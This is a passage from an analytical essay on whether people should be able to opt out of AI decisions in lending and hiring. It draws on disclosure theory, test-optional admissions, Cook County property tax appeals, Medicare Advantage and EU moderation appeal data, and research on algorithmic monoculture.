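A right to stay silent can be worth very little. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with each showing in 1981 that if people can prove any true claim about themselves, all the evidence comes out. Economists call this process unravelling.

Imagine five job applicants with certified test scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, none of whom has to reveal a score. If all stay silent, the employer assumes the average, 60. The applicants with 80 and 100 then gain by revealing their scores. The three who remain silent average 40, so the one with 60 reveals hers. The remaining two average 30, so the applicant with 40 does the same. Only the applicant with 20 is still silent, and the employer can infer that score from the silence.

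Scott Peppet, a law professor, applied this reasoning to personal data in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). In one of his examples, careful drivers let a car insurer monitor their driving in exchange for a discount. Once enough of them have agreed, the insurer can treat a refusal as a sign of carelessness. Privacy law usually lets people decide whether to hand over information, but Peppet argues that this control doesn't help much if others draw conclusions from a refusal.

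The same could happen with a bank's opt-out. In the loan example, 18% of those who opted out would default. Suppose the bank responds by charging them more, and half of the good borrowers among them return to the model. The default rate among those still opting out rises to 31%, although no one has become more likely to default. The bank now has grounds to charge even more. The process stops when the good borrowers who remain have reasons strong enough to outweigh the extra charge, such as a serious mistake in their credit record.

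Complete unravelling happens only under demanding conditions, and *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists several obstacles economists have identified. The audience may not know whether a silent person has any evidence to show. Disclosure may be costly. The audience may also not be suspicious enough of silence, as Jin, Luca and Martin found in a 2021 laboratory experiment. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that if people's costs of disclosing vary and are hidden from others, some people will regularly reveal even unfavourable news, so disclosure no longer proves quality.

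Each of these obstacles has a counterpart when people choose between AI and human judgment. An applicant for a loan usually doesn't know the model's score, so she can't be hiding it. She may want a human because she has no smartphone, works nights, or dislikes talking to machines. The more such reasons a bank's applicants have, the less the bank can infer from a request for a human. A bank can easily weaken this protection by showing applicants their scores before asking whether they want a loan officer. Those with high scores will then mostly accept the model's decision, so a request for a human will become much stronger evidence of a low score.

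Other information about the applicant changes how much a refusal matters. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, studied people who could reveal or withhold private information when the audience also had a public signal about them. In their laboratory experiment, people with more favourable public signals disclosed less, and the audience judged their silence more kindly. By the same logic, a borrower with a long record of repaying loans could ask for a human without raising much suspicion. A recent immigrant with no credit history has less evidence to counter suspicion if she makes the same request, even though a model is more likely to lack the information required to assess her.

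### Test-optional college admissions

Many American colleges stopped requiring SAT or ACT scores during the pandemic and let applicants decide whether to submit them. This resembles opting out of an AI decision, because the applicant chooses whether a standard measure counts and the college sees the choice.

Dartmouth College made test scores optional for applicants in 2020. In early 2024, the Dartmouth researchers Elizabeth Cascio, Bruce Sacerdote, Doug Staiger and Michele Tine published a report on the results. They could see the scores that applicants had withheld, because the college gets access to them after making its decisions. Many disadvantaged applicants had withheld SAT scores in the 1400s, out of 1600, that would have helped them. Those scores were low for Dartmouth, but they were excellent for the applicants' schools and neighbourhoods, which was the comparison the admissions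 office used. Dartmouth brought back the test requirement soon after the report.

In a 2025 paper, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine estimated that high-achieving disadvantaged applicants more than tripled their chances of admission by submitting a score. Some of that gap may reflect other strengths of the people who submitted. Still, unravelling should have led these applicants to reveal their scores, and those who withheld them did so because they misjudged how the college would read them. An optional measure can thus hurt people who decline it, even if the decision-maker doesn't want to punish them, because they lose the favourable evidence it would have provided.

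Loan applicants can misjudge a model, as some of the women in Irlenbusch and colleagues' experiment misjudged ChatGPT. People who know someone at the bank or can pay for advice are more likely to learn how the model treats applications like theirs.

Wouter Dessein, Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik argue in *Test-Optional Admissions* that social pressure explains why a college would choose to see less information when it could ignore any score it didn't care about. A college that admits a talented musician with a low score faces public disapproval if the score is on file. If the musician withholds the score, the disapproval is milder because critics can judge only the average of everyone who applied without one.

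In one model of test-optional admissions, the college decides what score to assume for applicants who don't submit one. If it assumes 1400, applicants who scored below 1400 have a reason not to submit, so the true average of those who don't submit must be lower than 1400. The college knows this and accepts the error in exchange for less criticism. A generous assumption therefore protects people who opt out only as long as the organisation benefits from making it. A college gains freedom to admit the students it wants, but a bank that assumes people who opt out are average borrowers mostly makes more bad loans.

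Withholding a test score differs from opting out of an AI decision in several ways. Test-takers know their scores, while few loan applicants know what a model would predict about them. A college may get nothing in place of a missing score, but a loan officer who replaces a model can ask questions and look for other evidence, so the bank depends less on guessing what the refusal means. Finally, many students who applied without scores during the pandemic had been unable to take a test, an innocent explanation that a loan applicant who opts out may not have.

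### Stopping the choice from counting against people

Chicago Booth suggests that protecting weaker applicants may require limiting how employers use personal data, or assigning interviewers arbitrarily. Random assignment removes the signal because nobody chooses. But it also removes the opt-out, so a borrower whose circumstances a model can't handle gets a human decision only by chance.

Hiding the choice from the decision-maker would let people keep the opt-out. This is straightforward if someone other than the interviewer makes the final decision from a written summary that doesn't reveal who conducted the interview. It is harder when the human decides alone. If a loan officer sees only applicants who opted out, she knows what each of them chose.

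The bank can avoid this by also sending her some applicants at random. The remote interviews in the Philippines worked this way as a side effect of the experiment. Only about 15% of the people recruiters interviewed had asked for a human, and only about 21% of those the AI interviewed had asked for the AI; the company had assigned the rest. With those proportions, the chances of being qualified in the first example would change from 67% and 45% to about 52% and 49%, and an employer would learn almost nothing from the track alone. But the bank would have to pay loan officers to decide many cases where the applicant hadn't asked for a human, and it would make more mistakes if the model is more accurate than they are.

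A legal ban on using the choice to judge people would be cheaper. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* said that nobody should be disadvantaged for opting out, and the privacy statute behind California's new rules bars businesses from retaliating against people, including job applicants, for using their rights under it. Regulators can enforce such a ban against open penalties, because a fee for seeing a loan officer, a six-week wait or a lower borrowing limit would appear in the bank's published terms or its records. An inspector can also check whether a scoring model takes the choice as an input, although other inputs, such as the time between application and decision, may reveal it indirectly.

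When a loan officer infers something about an applicant from the choice to opt out, the inference leaves no record. Comparing approval rates can't show whether officers hold the choice against applicants, because a low rate under human review could mean that they do, that they are strict with everybody, or that riskier borrowers tend to opt out.

An experiment in an online labour market suggests how to separate these explanations. In *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) let all workers pay for a badge showing that they were available, but displayed the badges only to a random group of employers. Workers who bought a badge were better than average, and employers who could see the badges sought those workers out more. A bank could likewise randomly assign some other applicants to human officers alongside those who had opted out, and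 tell the officers who had opted out in only a random half of cases. If people who opted out did worse when the officer knew, the officers would be holding it against them.

To reliably detect a fall in approvals from 10% to 8%, a bank would need about 3,200 opt-outs in each half of such a test. A national lender could collect that many, but a small employer never would. A ban would therefore constrain mainly the largest organisations, and even then it would depend on their cooperation.

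Employers might also respond to an effective ban by withdrawing the choice. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, an employer that must ignore the choice does worse than one that assigns interviewers itself. California's rules allow a business to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, and a business that can't use the information in an opt-out has one more reason to choose the appeal. Reviewers may also draw conclusions from a request for an appeal, but they usually know already that the model refused the applicant, and this is likely to influence them more than her request.

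## What has happened where people could leave a standard process for individual review?

Researchers have rarely followed a real opt-out from AI decisions over several years. The nearest evidence comes from appeals in three large systems, where a standard process decides first and people can then ask for an individual review: property tax valuation in the United States, treatment approval by private Medicare insurers, and content moderation on online platforms in the EU. Property tax appeals are the closest to an opt-out, because any owner can ask for a review, even if the valuation has not gone up.

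### Property tax in Cook County, Illinois

American local governments tax homes based on their estimated sale prices. Few homes sell each year, so assessors estimate the value of the rest with statistical models built on recent sales, a method called mass appraisal. The assessor in Cook County, which includes Chicago, revalues most properties every three years. The models often lack important facts, such as the condition of the interior. An owner who disagrees with a valuation can appeal to the Assessor's Office, to the Board of Review, or to both in turn. The Board is a separate agency under three elected commissioners, and its analysts consider evidence such as private appraisals and the values of similar properties.

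One owner's successful appeal usually raises other owners' bills, because school districts and other local bodies decide the total to collect and the valuations mainly determine how owners share it.

In *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025), the Cook County Treasurer's Office analysed more than 2 million appeals from 2021 to 2023. The table shows its results for homes, grouped by the median household income of the neighbourhood.

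| Neighbourhood income | Owners who appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Cut in total value of homes | Change in home tax bills due to all appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11% | 38% | 1.2% | +9.8% |
| $50,000–$74,999 | 19% | 36% | 1.2% | +8.0% |
| $75,000–$99,999 | 25% | 38% | 1.4% | +7.5% |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 35% | 40% | 2.4% | +6.4% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% | 44% | 3.3% | +5.2% |

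Bills rose even in the richest neighbourhoods because businesses won about 90% of the total reduction in value. Almost two-thirds of businesses appealed, and 47% did so in all three years, compared with 11% of homes. Appeals cut business tax bills by 12.5% and moved about $1.9 billion of tax onto homeowners. Poorer neighbourhoods tend to have more business property, which explains part of their larger increases. But homeowners who didn't appeal also did worse than neighbours who did. In the poorest neighbourhoods, their bills rose by 11.1%, compared with 3.7% for those who appealed.

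Owners appealed 36% of valuations in mostly white neighbourhoods, 14% in mostly Latino ones and 11% in mostly Black ones. Appeal rates still differed by racial makeup among neighbourhoods with similar incomes. In revaluation years, appeals cut the valuations of those homes by about 7% in all three kinds of neighbourhood, so most of the difference in total savings came from how many owners appealed.

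Some of the gap in appeals has innocent causes. The Treasurer's Office notes that the 2021 revaluation lowered many values in poorer parts of Chicago, which gave owners there less reason to appeal. Condominium associations, which are more common in rich and white areas, also often appeal for a whole building at once, so many of the owners counted as appealing may have done nothing themselves.

Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, avoided some of these problems by comparing owners within the same small area. They found that Black and Hispanic residents across the United States paid 10% to 13% more property tax than white residents for the same public services. Just over half of that gap arose between neighbourhoods, because assessors' estimates respond less to neighbourhood characteristics than market prices do. Appeals added to the gap between neighbours. In Cook County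 from 2002 to 2015, about 15% of owners appealed in a typical year. Black owners were 1.1 percentage points less likely to appeal than white owners nearby, and 2.2 points less likely to win if they did. The economists roughly estimate that over a typical 14 years of ownership, these small differences could account for about half of the gap between neighbours.

### Why some owners don't appeal

*Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) tested whether help with filing would close the gap, in an experiment with 1,844 homeowners in Indianapolis. Before the experiment, 40% of the Black and Hispanic owners knew they could appeal, compared with 64% of the others. Among participants who received no help, 36% said they wanted to appeal but only 7% appealed.

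Giving owners a step-by-step guide and a completed form raised the share who appealed by 29 percentage points among Black and Hispanic owners and by 34 points among other owners. Some participants also had a one-in-four chance that the researchers would pay them $75 if the county didn't cut their tax by at least that much. This raised the share who appealed by another 14 points among Black and Hispanic owners but had no effect among other owners. Holz and colleagues conclude that some Black and Hispanic owners had not appealed because they expected the county to treat them unfairly.

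The extra appeals led to more tax cuts only for owners who weren't Black or Hispanic. Those owners became about twice as likely to get one. Black and Hispanic owners chose similar evidence, so the researchers suspect that assessors discriminated. In a separate test, assessors were less likely to answer emails asking for help when the sender's name suggested a Black or Hispanic homeowner. But the result on tax cuts is preliminary, because it covers only the first year's participants and the county had settled only about a third of their appeals. If those participants were typical of the whole sample, each of the four groups contained only about 40 Black and Hispanic owners. There is much stronger evidence that paperwork deters people from appealing, which means an owner who doesn't appeal may still be unhappy with the valuation.

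### Do appeals make valuations more accurate?

Appeals improve a valuation system if the owners who win are mostly those whose property the model overvalued, which often wasn't the case in Cook County. According to the Treasurer's Office, a 2017 investigation by the *Chicago Tribune* and University of Chicago researchers found that wealthier homeowners appealed more and won larger cuts, although the assessor was already more likely to undervalue their homes. Appeals therefore made the tax more regressive, with owners of cheaper homes paying a higher share of their home's value.

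According to the Treasurer's Office, a 2024 study for the county by the valuation consultant Joshua Myers and colleagues found that appeals had mixed results for business property. In Chicago, the assessor had overvalued businesses as a whole. The Board of Review lowered their valuations to about the right level, but left the most valuable properties undervalued. In the southern suburbs, the assessor had set the overall level correctly, and the Board then cut it too far. Neither the assessor's appeals process nor the Board's made similar properties more likely to end up with similar values.

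The Cook County Board of Review (2026) denies that it shifts the tax burden and says it corrects the assessor's mistakes. Its main example is how to value a building from its income. Dividing an annual income of $81,000 by a rate of 10% gives a value of $810,000. Adding 5.29 percentage points to the rate to allow for property tax lowers the value to about $530,000. The Board says the second method is correct, and a study by the county's tax reform group also recommends it.

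The Board may well be right about the method, but that is a poor reason to correct values one appeal at a time. If the assessor uses the first method and the Board uses the second, an owner who appeals gets a valuation 35% lower than the owner of an identical building who doesn't. An error that affects every building of a certain kind should be corrected in the assessor's model, so that the correction applies to all of them.

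Improvements to the model have helped many homeowners, who didn't have to appeal to benefit. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025) summarises a study by Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago, who found that changes to home valuations between 2019 and 2024 had "dramatically reduced" the regressivity. The press release comes from the office that made the changes, but the separate Treasurer's Office also reports a dramatic improvement.

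Appeals may also matter less when the two agencies agree on methods. The Cook County Assessor's Office reported in *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (August 2026) that Board decisions had moved less of the tax burden onto homeowners in the northern suburbs than in earlier years. It suggested that this was partly because the agencies agreed more closely on business values.

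### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. In 2024, about 33 million people were in Medicare Advantage, where a private insurer provides the cover. These insurers require advance approval for some care, especially expensive care such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. If an insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal, but the first appeal goes to the same insurer, whereas a homeowner can go to the Board of Review.

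The latest national figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered (about 380,000). Nobody appealed the remaining denials, about 3.6 million.

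The data don't show what happened to patients after those 3.6 million denials. Some may have submitted a new request, accepted a different treatment or paid for the care themselves, and others may have gone without.

KFF notes that some insurers use AI to review requests, but the government's figures don't separate those decisions from ones made by staff or by fixed rules. The figures therefore don't show that humans overturn 80% of AI denials. Since January 2026 the government has been testing AI and similar tools in traditional Medicare, the part it runs itself. The trial covers selected services, including some pain treatments, in six states. Its results should eventually be more informative about AI.

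A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. If the doctor supplies it on appeal, the denial and the approval may both have been correct given the evidence at the time. A better request form could prevent such denials without any need for review.

### Content moderation in the EU

Online platforms use software and human moderators to remove posts, restrict their reach and suspend accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms generally since February 2024. It requires larger ones to give users reasons for these decisions, say whether software made them, and let users complain for free. Under Article 20, a platform can't use software alone to settle complaints, and qualified staff must supervise the process.

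The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the act's first two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Those totals combine decisions by software and by moderators, so the reversal rate for automated removals alone may differ. Decisions normally stand when users don't complain, and the totals don't show how many of those users had good grounds to do so.

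Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. In a blog post on the complaint data, Maynard lists rates of 9.6% for YouTube and 11.8% for Snapchat, but 67.1% for Amazon, 90.3% for Google Shopping and 93.5% for the fashion retailer SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but gave no breakdown of the results. A seller whose product is removed can often fix the listing or send in a missing certificate, while someone who posted a prohibited video has nothing to add, so a higher reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a platform's first decisions were worse.

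Users who lose an appeal to a platform can take the dispute to an independent body, but very few do. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, while platforms left about 115 million contested decisions in place.

### How to read a reversal rate

A high reversal rate among appeals can be far from the error rate of the original decisions, although people often treat the two as the same. People who think they have a strong case are more likely to appeal, so those who appeal are not a random mix, and neither were the applicants in the experiments on choosing an interviewer.

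Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests and 100 of those denials are wrong. If 60% of the wrongly denied patients appeal and 5% of the rest do, the insurer receives 60 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 57% of the appealed denials, although only 10% of all denials were wrong.

Reviewed cases can also make a system look more accurate than it is, if the people it misjudges most often are the least able to appeal. Cook County had some of this problem, because its models tended to overvalue cheaper homes and owners in poorer neighbourhoods rarely appealed.

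Medicare Advantage appeals data barely narrow down how often insurers' denials were wrong. Assuming that every reversal corrected a mistake and every other reviewed denial was right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 9% to about 98%. The low figure applies if all the unappealed denials were right, and the high figure if they were all wrong.

The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials throughout. If the earlier appeals had already included most of the strong cases, the added appeals should have failed more often and lowered the overturn rate. The consistently high rate therefore suggests that many of the denials people didn't appeal would also have been overturned, though the mix of insurers and treatments changed over those years, which could hide a decline in that rate.

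There is no simple way to convert a reversal rate into an error rate, because it is hard to correct for which denials people choose to appeal. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 64% of the time. They appealed 20% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26% of the time. This would make sense if only people with the best cases appeal when appeals are rare. But among the Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, and the lowest reversal rate, at 51%.

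Appeals, like opt-outs, also miss mistakes in people's favour, such as a valuation that is too low. An organisation could find mistakes in both directions by giving reviewers a random sample of all its decisions without telling them the original result. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish an estimated error rate for their automated moderation. This rate would be more useful than the reversal rate if platforms based it on such samples.

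Property tax also provides better evidence because some homes later sell. Researchers can compare the sale price with the model's value and the value after an appeal to judge the reviewer as well as the model. The published data contain no similar outside check on insurers' reversals.

### Costs, delays and persistence

For the 2024 tax year, the Board of Review handled about 274,000 appeals with a budget of $21.2 million and 167 approved posts. That is about $77 per appeal, although the budget also pays for other work, such as defending the Board's decisions at the next level of appeal. The figure leaves out owners' time and lawyers' fees.

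At that price, an individual review can't be very thorough. Even if all 167 people did nothing but decide appeals, each would have to decide six or seven every working day. For most owners, human judgment means an analyst looking at a file, since fewer than 5% of appeals involved a request for a hearing. The Board says its analysts carry out the same review whether or not an owner requests one.

Platforms handle far more cases. The 165 million contested decisions in the EU amount to about 226,000 a day, almost as many as the Board of Review receives in a year. Platforms probably use software for much of this work, which Article 20 permits as long as staff supervise it. Some of the 50 million reversals may therefore be the result of one automated check overriding another, with little human judgment involved.

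Delays also make a review less useful. Homeowners who lose at the Board of Review can go to a state appeal board, which had more than 80,000 cases waiting in June 2022 and took more than two years to decide most of them. The Board of Review says the backlog has since fallen from four years to two and a half. When owners win late refunds, schools and other local bodies can recover the money through everyone's later bills, which added $136 million to county property taxes in 2023. Medicare Advantage insurers can take up to 30 days to decide an ordinary appeal about future care, or 72 hours for an urgent one. A patient whose condition worsens during the wait can't recover the lost time, whereas a homeowner who wins late still gets the money back. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must handle complaints promptly but have no fixed deadline, so a shop or a news page may get its post back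 after people have stopped looking for it.

All of these systems reward people for asking, and some reward them for asking repeatedly. Reviewers' judgments vary somewhat at random, so even a groundless appeal has some chance of success. If an owner whose property is correctly valued has an independent 20% chance of winning each year, she has a 49% chance of winning at least once in three years. A business that pays a lawyer to file every year benefits from this far more than a homeowner who appeals once. But appealing every year doesn't by itself prove abuse, since an assessor who uses the wrong method will repeat the mistake.

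Having a lawyer doesn't seem to decide whether homeowners succeed. In the Board's 2024 figures for homes other than condominiums, 58% of owners who represented themselves won a reduction, compared with 49% of those with a lawyer. Lawyers may routinely file many weak cases, while people who represent themselves may file only when the valuation looks clearly wrong. Owners of business property did better with a lawyer (55% won a reduction, compared with 28% without one), perhaps because the evidence is more technical.

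Reversing decisions on appeal can also cost an organisation little. An insurer that approves four out of five appealed requests still avoids paying for many of the requests that nobody appeals. Centene, for example, denied 12.3% of requests in 2024, well above the average, and overturned 95.5% of the denials that people appealed. Missing paperwork in the original requests could also explain these figures, and KFF's data don't show which explanation is right. Either way, patients had to appeal to get care that the insurer was willing to approve.

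## Does an opt-out make outcomes fairer or less consistent?

When an insurer overturns most of the refusals it reconsiders, two patients with the same illness and paperwork can get different answers because only one appealed. An opt-out from AI decisions can likewise lead to different outcomes for similar people. Some of these differences are unfair, while others arise because a human corrects a mistake that the model would have made about everybody.

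### Like cases and particular cases

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses two standards of fairness that go back to Aristotle. Consistency means treating like cases alike, so two borrowers in the same relevant circumstances should get the same answer. Individual justice means judging people on their own qualities and circumstances rather than on generalisations about similar people. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

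A fixed model is consistent in that it normally gives the same output for the same data. But it can't deliver individual justice, because it treats everyone with the same recorded features alike. A computer science measure called "individual fairness" requires a model to give similar people similar results, but Binns points out that this is still generalisation, only about much smaller groups. A loan officer who can ask questions might find out what is different about a borrower.

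Fairness and consistency conflict less than they seem to. As Binns notes, "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone decides which similarities matter. Two borrowers with identical forms are in different positions if one of them starts a well-paid job on Monday. An officer who discovers this and approves only her is being both fair and consistent, even though the bank's records show identical files with different results. Refusing the other borrower for an irrelevant reason, such as the time of day, would be unfair and inconsistent.

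Records alone often can't show which of these happened. For *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers at Duke University trained a separate model on each magistrate's decisions in misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. In some cases, magistrates differed substantially over defendants who were similar in the court data, but a magistrate may have responded to something said at the hearing.

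### What a second track costs in consistency

Suppose a bank's model always approves a certain borderline file, while a loan officer approves it with probability *p*. A share *q* of the applicants who have this file opt out. Two of them get different results if both see officers and the officers disagree, or if one stays with the model and the other sees an officer who refuses. The chance of that is

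*q*² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

If officers approve the file 70% of the time and 10% of applicants opt out, about 5.8% of pairs get different results. The figure is zero if nobody opts out and 42% if everyone does. An opt-out that few people use therefore keeps most of the model's consistency.

Nearly all of the 5.8% comes from pairs split between the tracks, so it depends mostly on how often officers disagree with the model, not with each other. If officers always refused this file, each track would be perfectly consistent, but 18% of pairs would still get different results.

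Consistency has no value when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose the model refuses everyone with a particular file, although all of them would repay, and officers again approve 70%. Without an opt-out, all of these applicants are wrongly refused. If 10% opt out, 7% of applicants get the loan they should have had, and about 13% of pairs get different results. Those still refused are no worse off than before, so the old system's greater consistency does not seem to have helped anyone.

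It may also matter that applicants chose their track. Binns describes luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from brute luck but not when they come from free choices with foreseeable results. On this view, a borrower who opts out knowing that officers refuse 30% of files like hers has taken an informed risk and can't complain of injustice if she is refused. But few borrowers know what the model would have decided or how strict the officers are, and none chooses the officer. To defend unequal results as the product of choice, a bank would first have to publish approval rates for both tracks.

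### When one group opts out more than another

An opt-out can also create a gap in approval rates between groups that the model and the officers each treat equally. Suppose two equally qualified groups apply for loans, and the model approves 60% of each while officers approve 75% of each. If 20% of one group and 5% of the other opt out, the bank approves 63% of the first group and 60.75% of the second. This gap of 2.25 percentage points is the difference between the groups' opt-out rates multiplied by the difference between the officers' and the model's approval rates.

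The group that opts out more gains if officers are more lenient than the AI and loses if they are stricter. If officers approved only 45%, the two groups' overall approval rates would be 57% and 59.25%, with the lower rate going to the group that trusts AI less, because more of its members opt out.

The usual American test for discrimination in hiring would not detect a gap of this size. Under the "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. An employer with the approval rates in the first example would have a ratio of 96%. Even if everyone in one group opted out and nobody in the other did, the ratio would be 60 to 75, or exactly 80%, which still passes.

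Gaps in uptake can be much wider than the 15 points assumed here, as they were for property tax appeals in Cook County. But nobody has published comparable figures by race or income for a true opt-out from AI decisions.

### When only some people reach a human

Organisations can also ration human judgment without offering anyone a choice. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale analyse how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions made in several stages, some automated and some human. They warn that a process can have adequate human input in general but give some people none, and that automation at an early stage can rule out results a human might have chosen later.

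Suppose an employer's model screens out half of one group and 30% of another, equally qualified group, and a recruiter then hires half of the remaining applicants from each. She treats both groups identically, but the employer hires 25% of the first group and 35% of the second. She can't correct the model's error because she never sees the people it screened out. Letting applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer wouldn't help those people either, because they are rejected before the interview.

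Binns and Veale also ask where in such a chain the legal "decision" takes place, and whether an effect counts as significant if it could happen or only once it has. They doubt that courts and regulators can find clear, fair and consistent interpretations. In a 2022 review for the legal journal Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt suggests that the law's focus on the final decision may be the most serious problem they identify. The SCHUFA ruling has since reduced this problem for credit scores, but applicants still have to find out that they were removed at an early stage.

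Models from the company pymetrics judged job applicants by how they played a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and the researchers think employers very likely rejected those without a person considering them.

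Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each job separately, as American guidelines require, about 11% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Black applicants to these jobs were therefore markedly less likely to reach a human. The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so they couldn't tell whether the people screened out would have done the jobs well.

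### One model at every employer

The pymetrics data also bear on the best fairness argument for a second track. An employer with an odd theory of what makes a good worker does limited harm, because the people it rejects can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same theory, those people will be rejected everywhere. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

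Suppose five banks use one model, which refuses 10% of creditworthy borrowers. All five banks refuse those same borrowers. Loan officers refuse 20% of creditworthy borrowers, so they do worse on each decision. But a borrower needs only one approval, and if the officers' errors are independent, a creditworthy borrower who sees an officer at each bank has only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of five refusals. In practice, though, officers share prejudices and rules of thumb. If 5% of creditworthy borrowers look bad to every officer, at least 5% will get five refusals.

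Monoculture can also make employers worse off. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. If two employers each hire one person from the same ranked list, the first takes the top candidate and the second gets the next name, so any mistake in the list affects both. An independent evaluation might have found a strong candidate whom the list ranked too low. Each employer may still prefer the algorithm, because it gains the extra accuracy while some of the harm from lost variety falls on the other employer.

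Later theoretical work suggests a smaller risk. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, though it doesn't settle whether this holds in other models. Even if the total loss is small, the few people whom every employer rejects could still suffer a severe loss.

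*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture shuts out more people. If three firms share a ranking and each hires the best candidate still available, the person ranked third is rejected by two firms and hired by the last. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Only who those people are changes, which would be especially troubling if monoculture made exclusion more likely for people of one race or gender. This is a good reply where places are limited, but it works less well for lending. Banks have no fixed number of loans, so a borrower with a mistaken score can be refused everywhere without anyone taking her place.

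Bommasani and several of the same colleagues had named this pattern outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They found that training models on shared data reliably made it worse, while building them on a common foundation model had mixed effects. The pymetrics study tested for the pattern in real hiring. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. A more careful comparison used each position's own rejection rate. It also found that more people were rejected for every position than independent decisions would produce, however many positions they applied to. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten.

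One likely cause is that pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly once could be judged on those results in every application during that time. A human track would have let that person produce new evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies used a mix of people and various algorithms to screen applicants, and the number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what chance would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and competent screeners will tend to reject the same weak candidates. Some of the excess at pymetrics may therefore reflect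 real differences between applicants that human recruiters would also have noticed.

The exclusion was also only partial. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. This worked for 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each of them. But people don't apply for every job. In a simulation, they applied more widely than in reality, though only for jobs that overlapped with their own searches. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

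Using several models might break the pattern without human involvement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues simulated firms that screened résumés with language models. Far more applicants were turned down by every firm when all the firms used one model than when they used different models, even models from the same company. The two admissions models that Lee and colleagues built were about equally accurate but often disagreed about the same applicant. A lender could choose at random between two such models for each applicant and lose little or no accuracy.

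That would also reduce consistency, just as a human track does, because a rejected applicant has a second chance only if someone else might judge the same file differently. Variety between banks is easier to defend than variety within one, because nobody expects two banks to have identical policies. A human track adds this variety only if the officers decide without seeing the shared model's score. Otherwise, officers at all five banks may approve the same mistake.

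### Does human discretion narrow gaps between groups?

The evidence is mixed on whether humans treat disadvantaged groups better than algorithms do, as people who distrust algorithms often hope. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County more than halved the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. Judges in Kentucky, however, overrode bail recommendations more harshly for Black defendants. In Avery and colleagues' hiring study, the tool's top quarter of candidates included more women and minority candidates than the recruiters' top quarter.

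Bommasani and colleagues cite further conflicting results from hiring. Some studies found that following an algorithm's recommendations brought in better or less traditional candidates. But a 2024 study by Bursell and Roumbanis of recruitment at a large company with many sites found that people using algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who judged alone. If that result holds elsewhere, an officer who sees the model's score could be worse for a minority applicant than one who doesn't.

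Among pymetrics positions, 11% failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants, and Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of the positions they studied. These percentages can't show whether the software or the companies' ordinary screening was more biased, because the pymetrics figure compares real applicants who may differ in other ways, while the experiment by Kline and colleagues used résumés that were equivalent by design.

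People could not choose who judged them in any of these studies, so the average effect of discretion on a group only roughly indicates how an opt-out would affect that group.

### Telling people what they would gain

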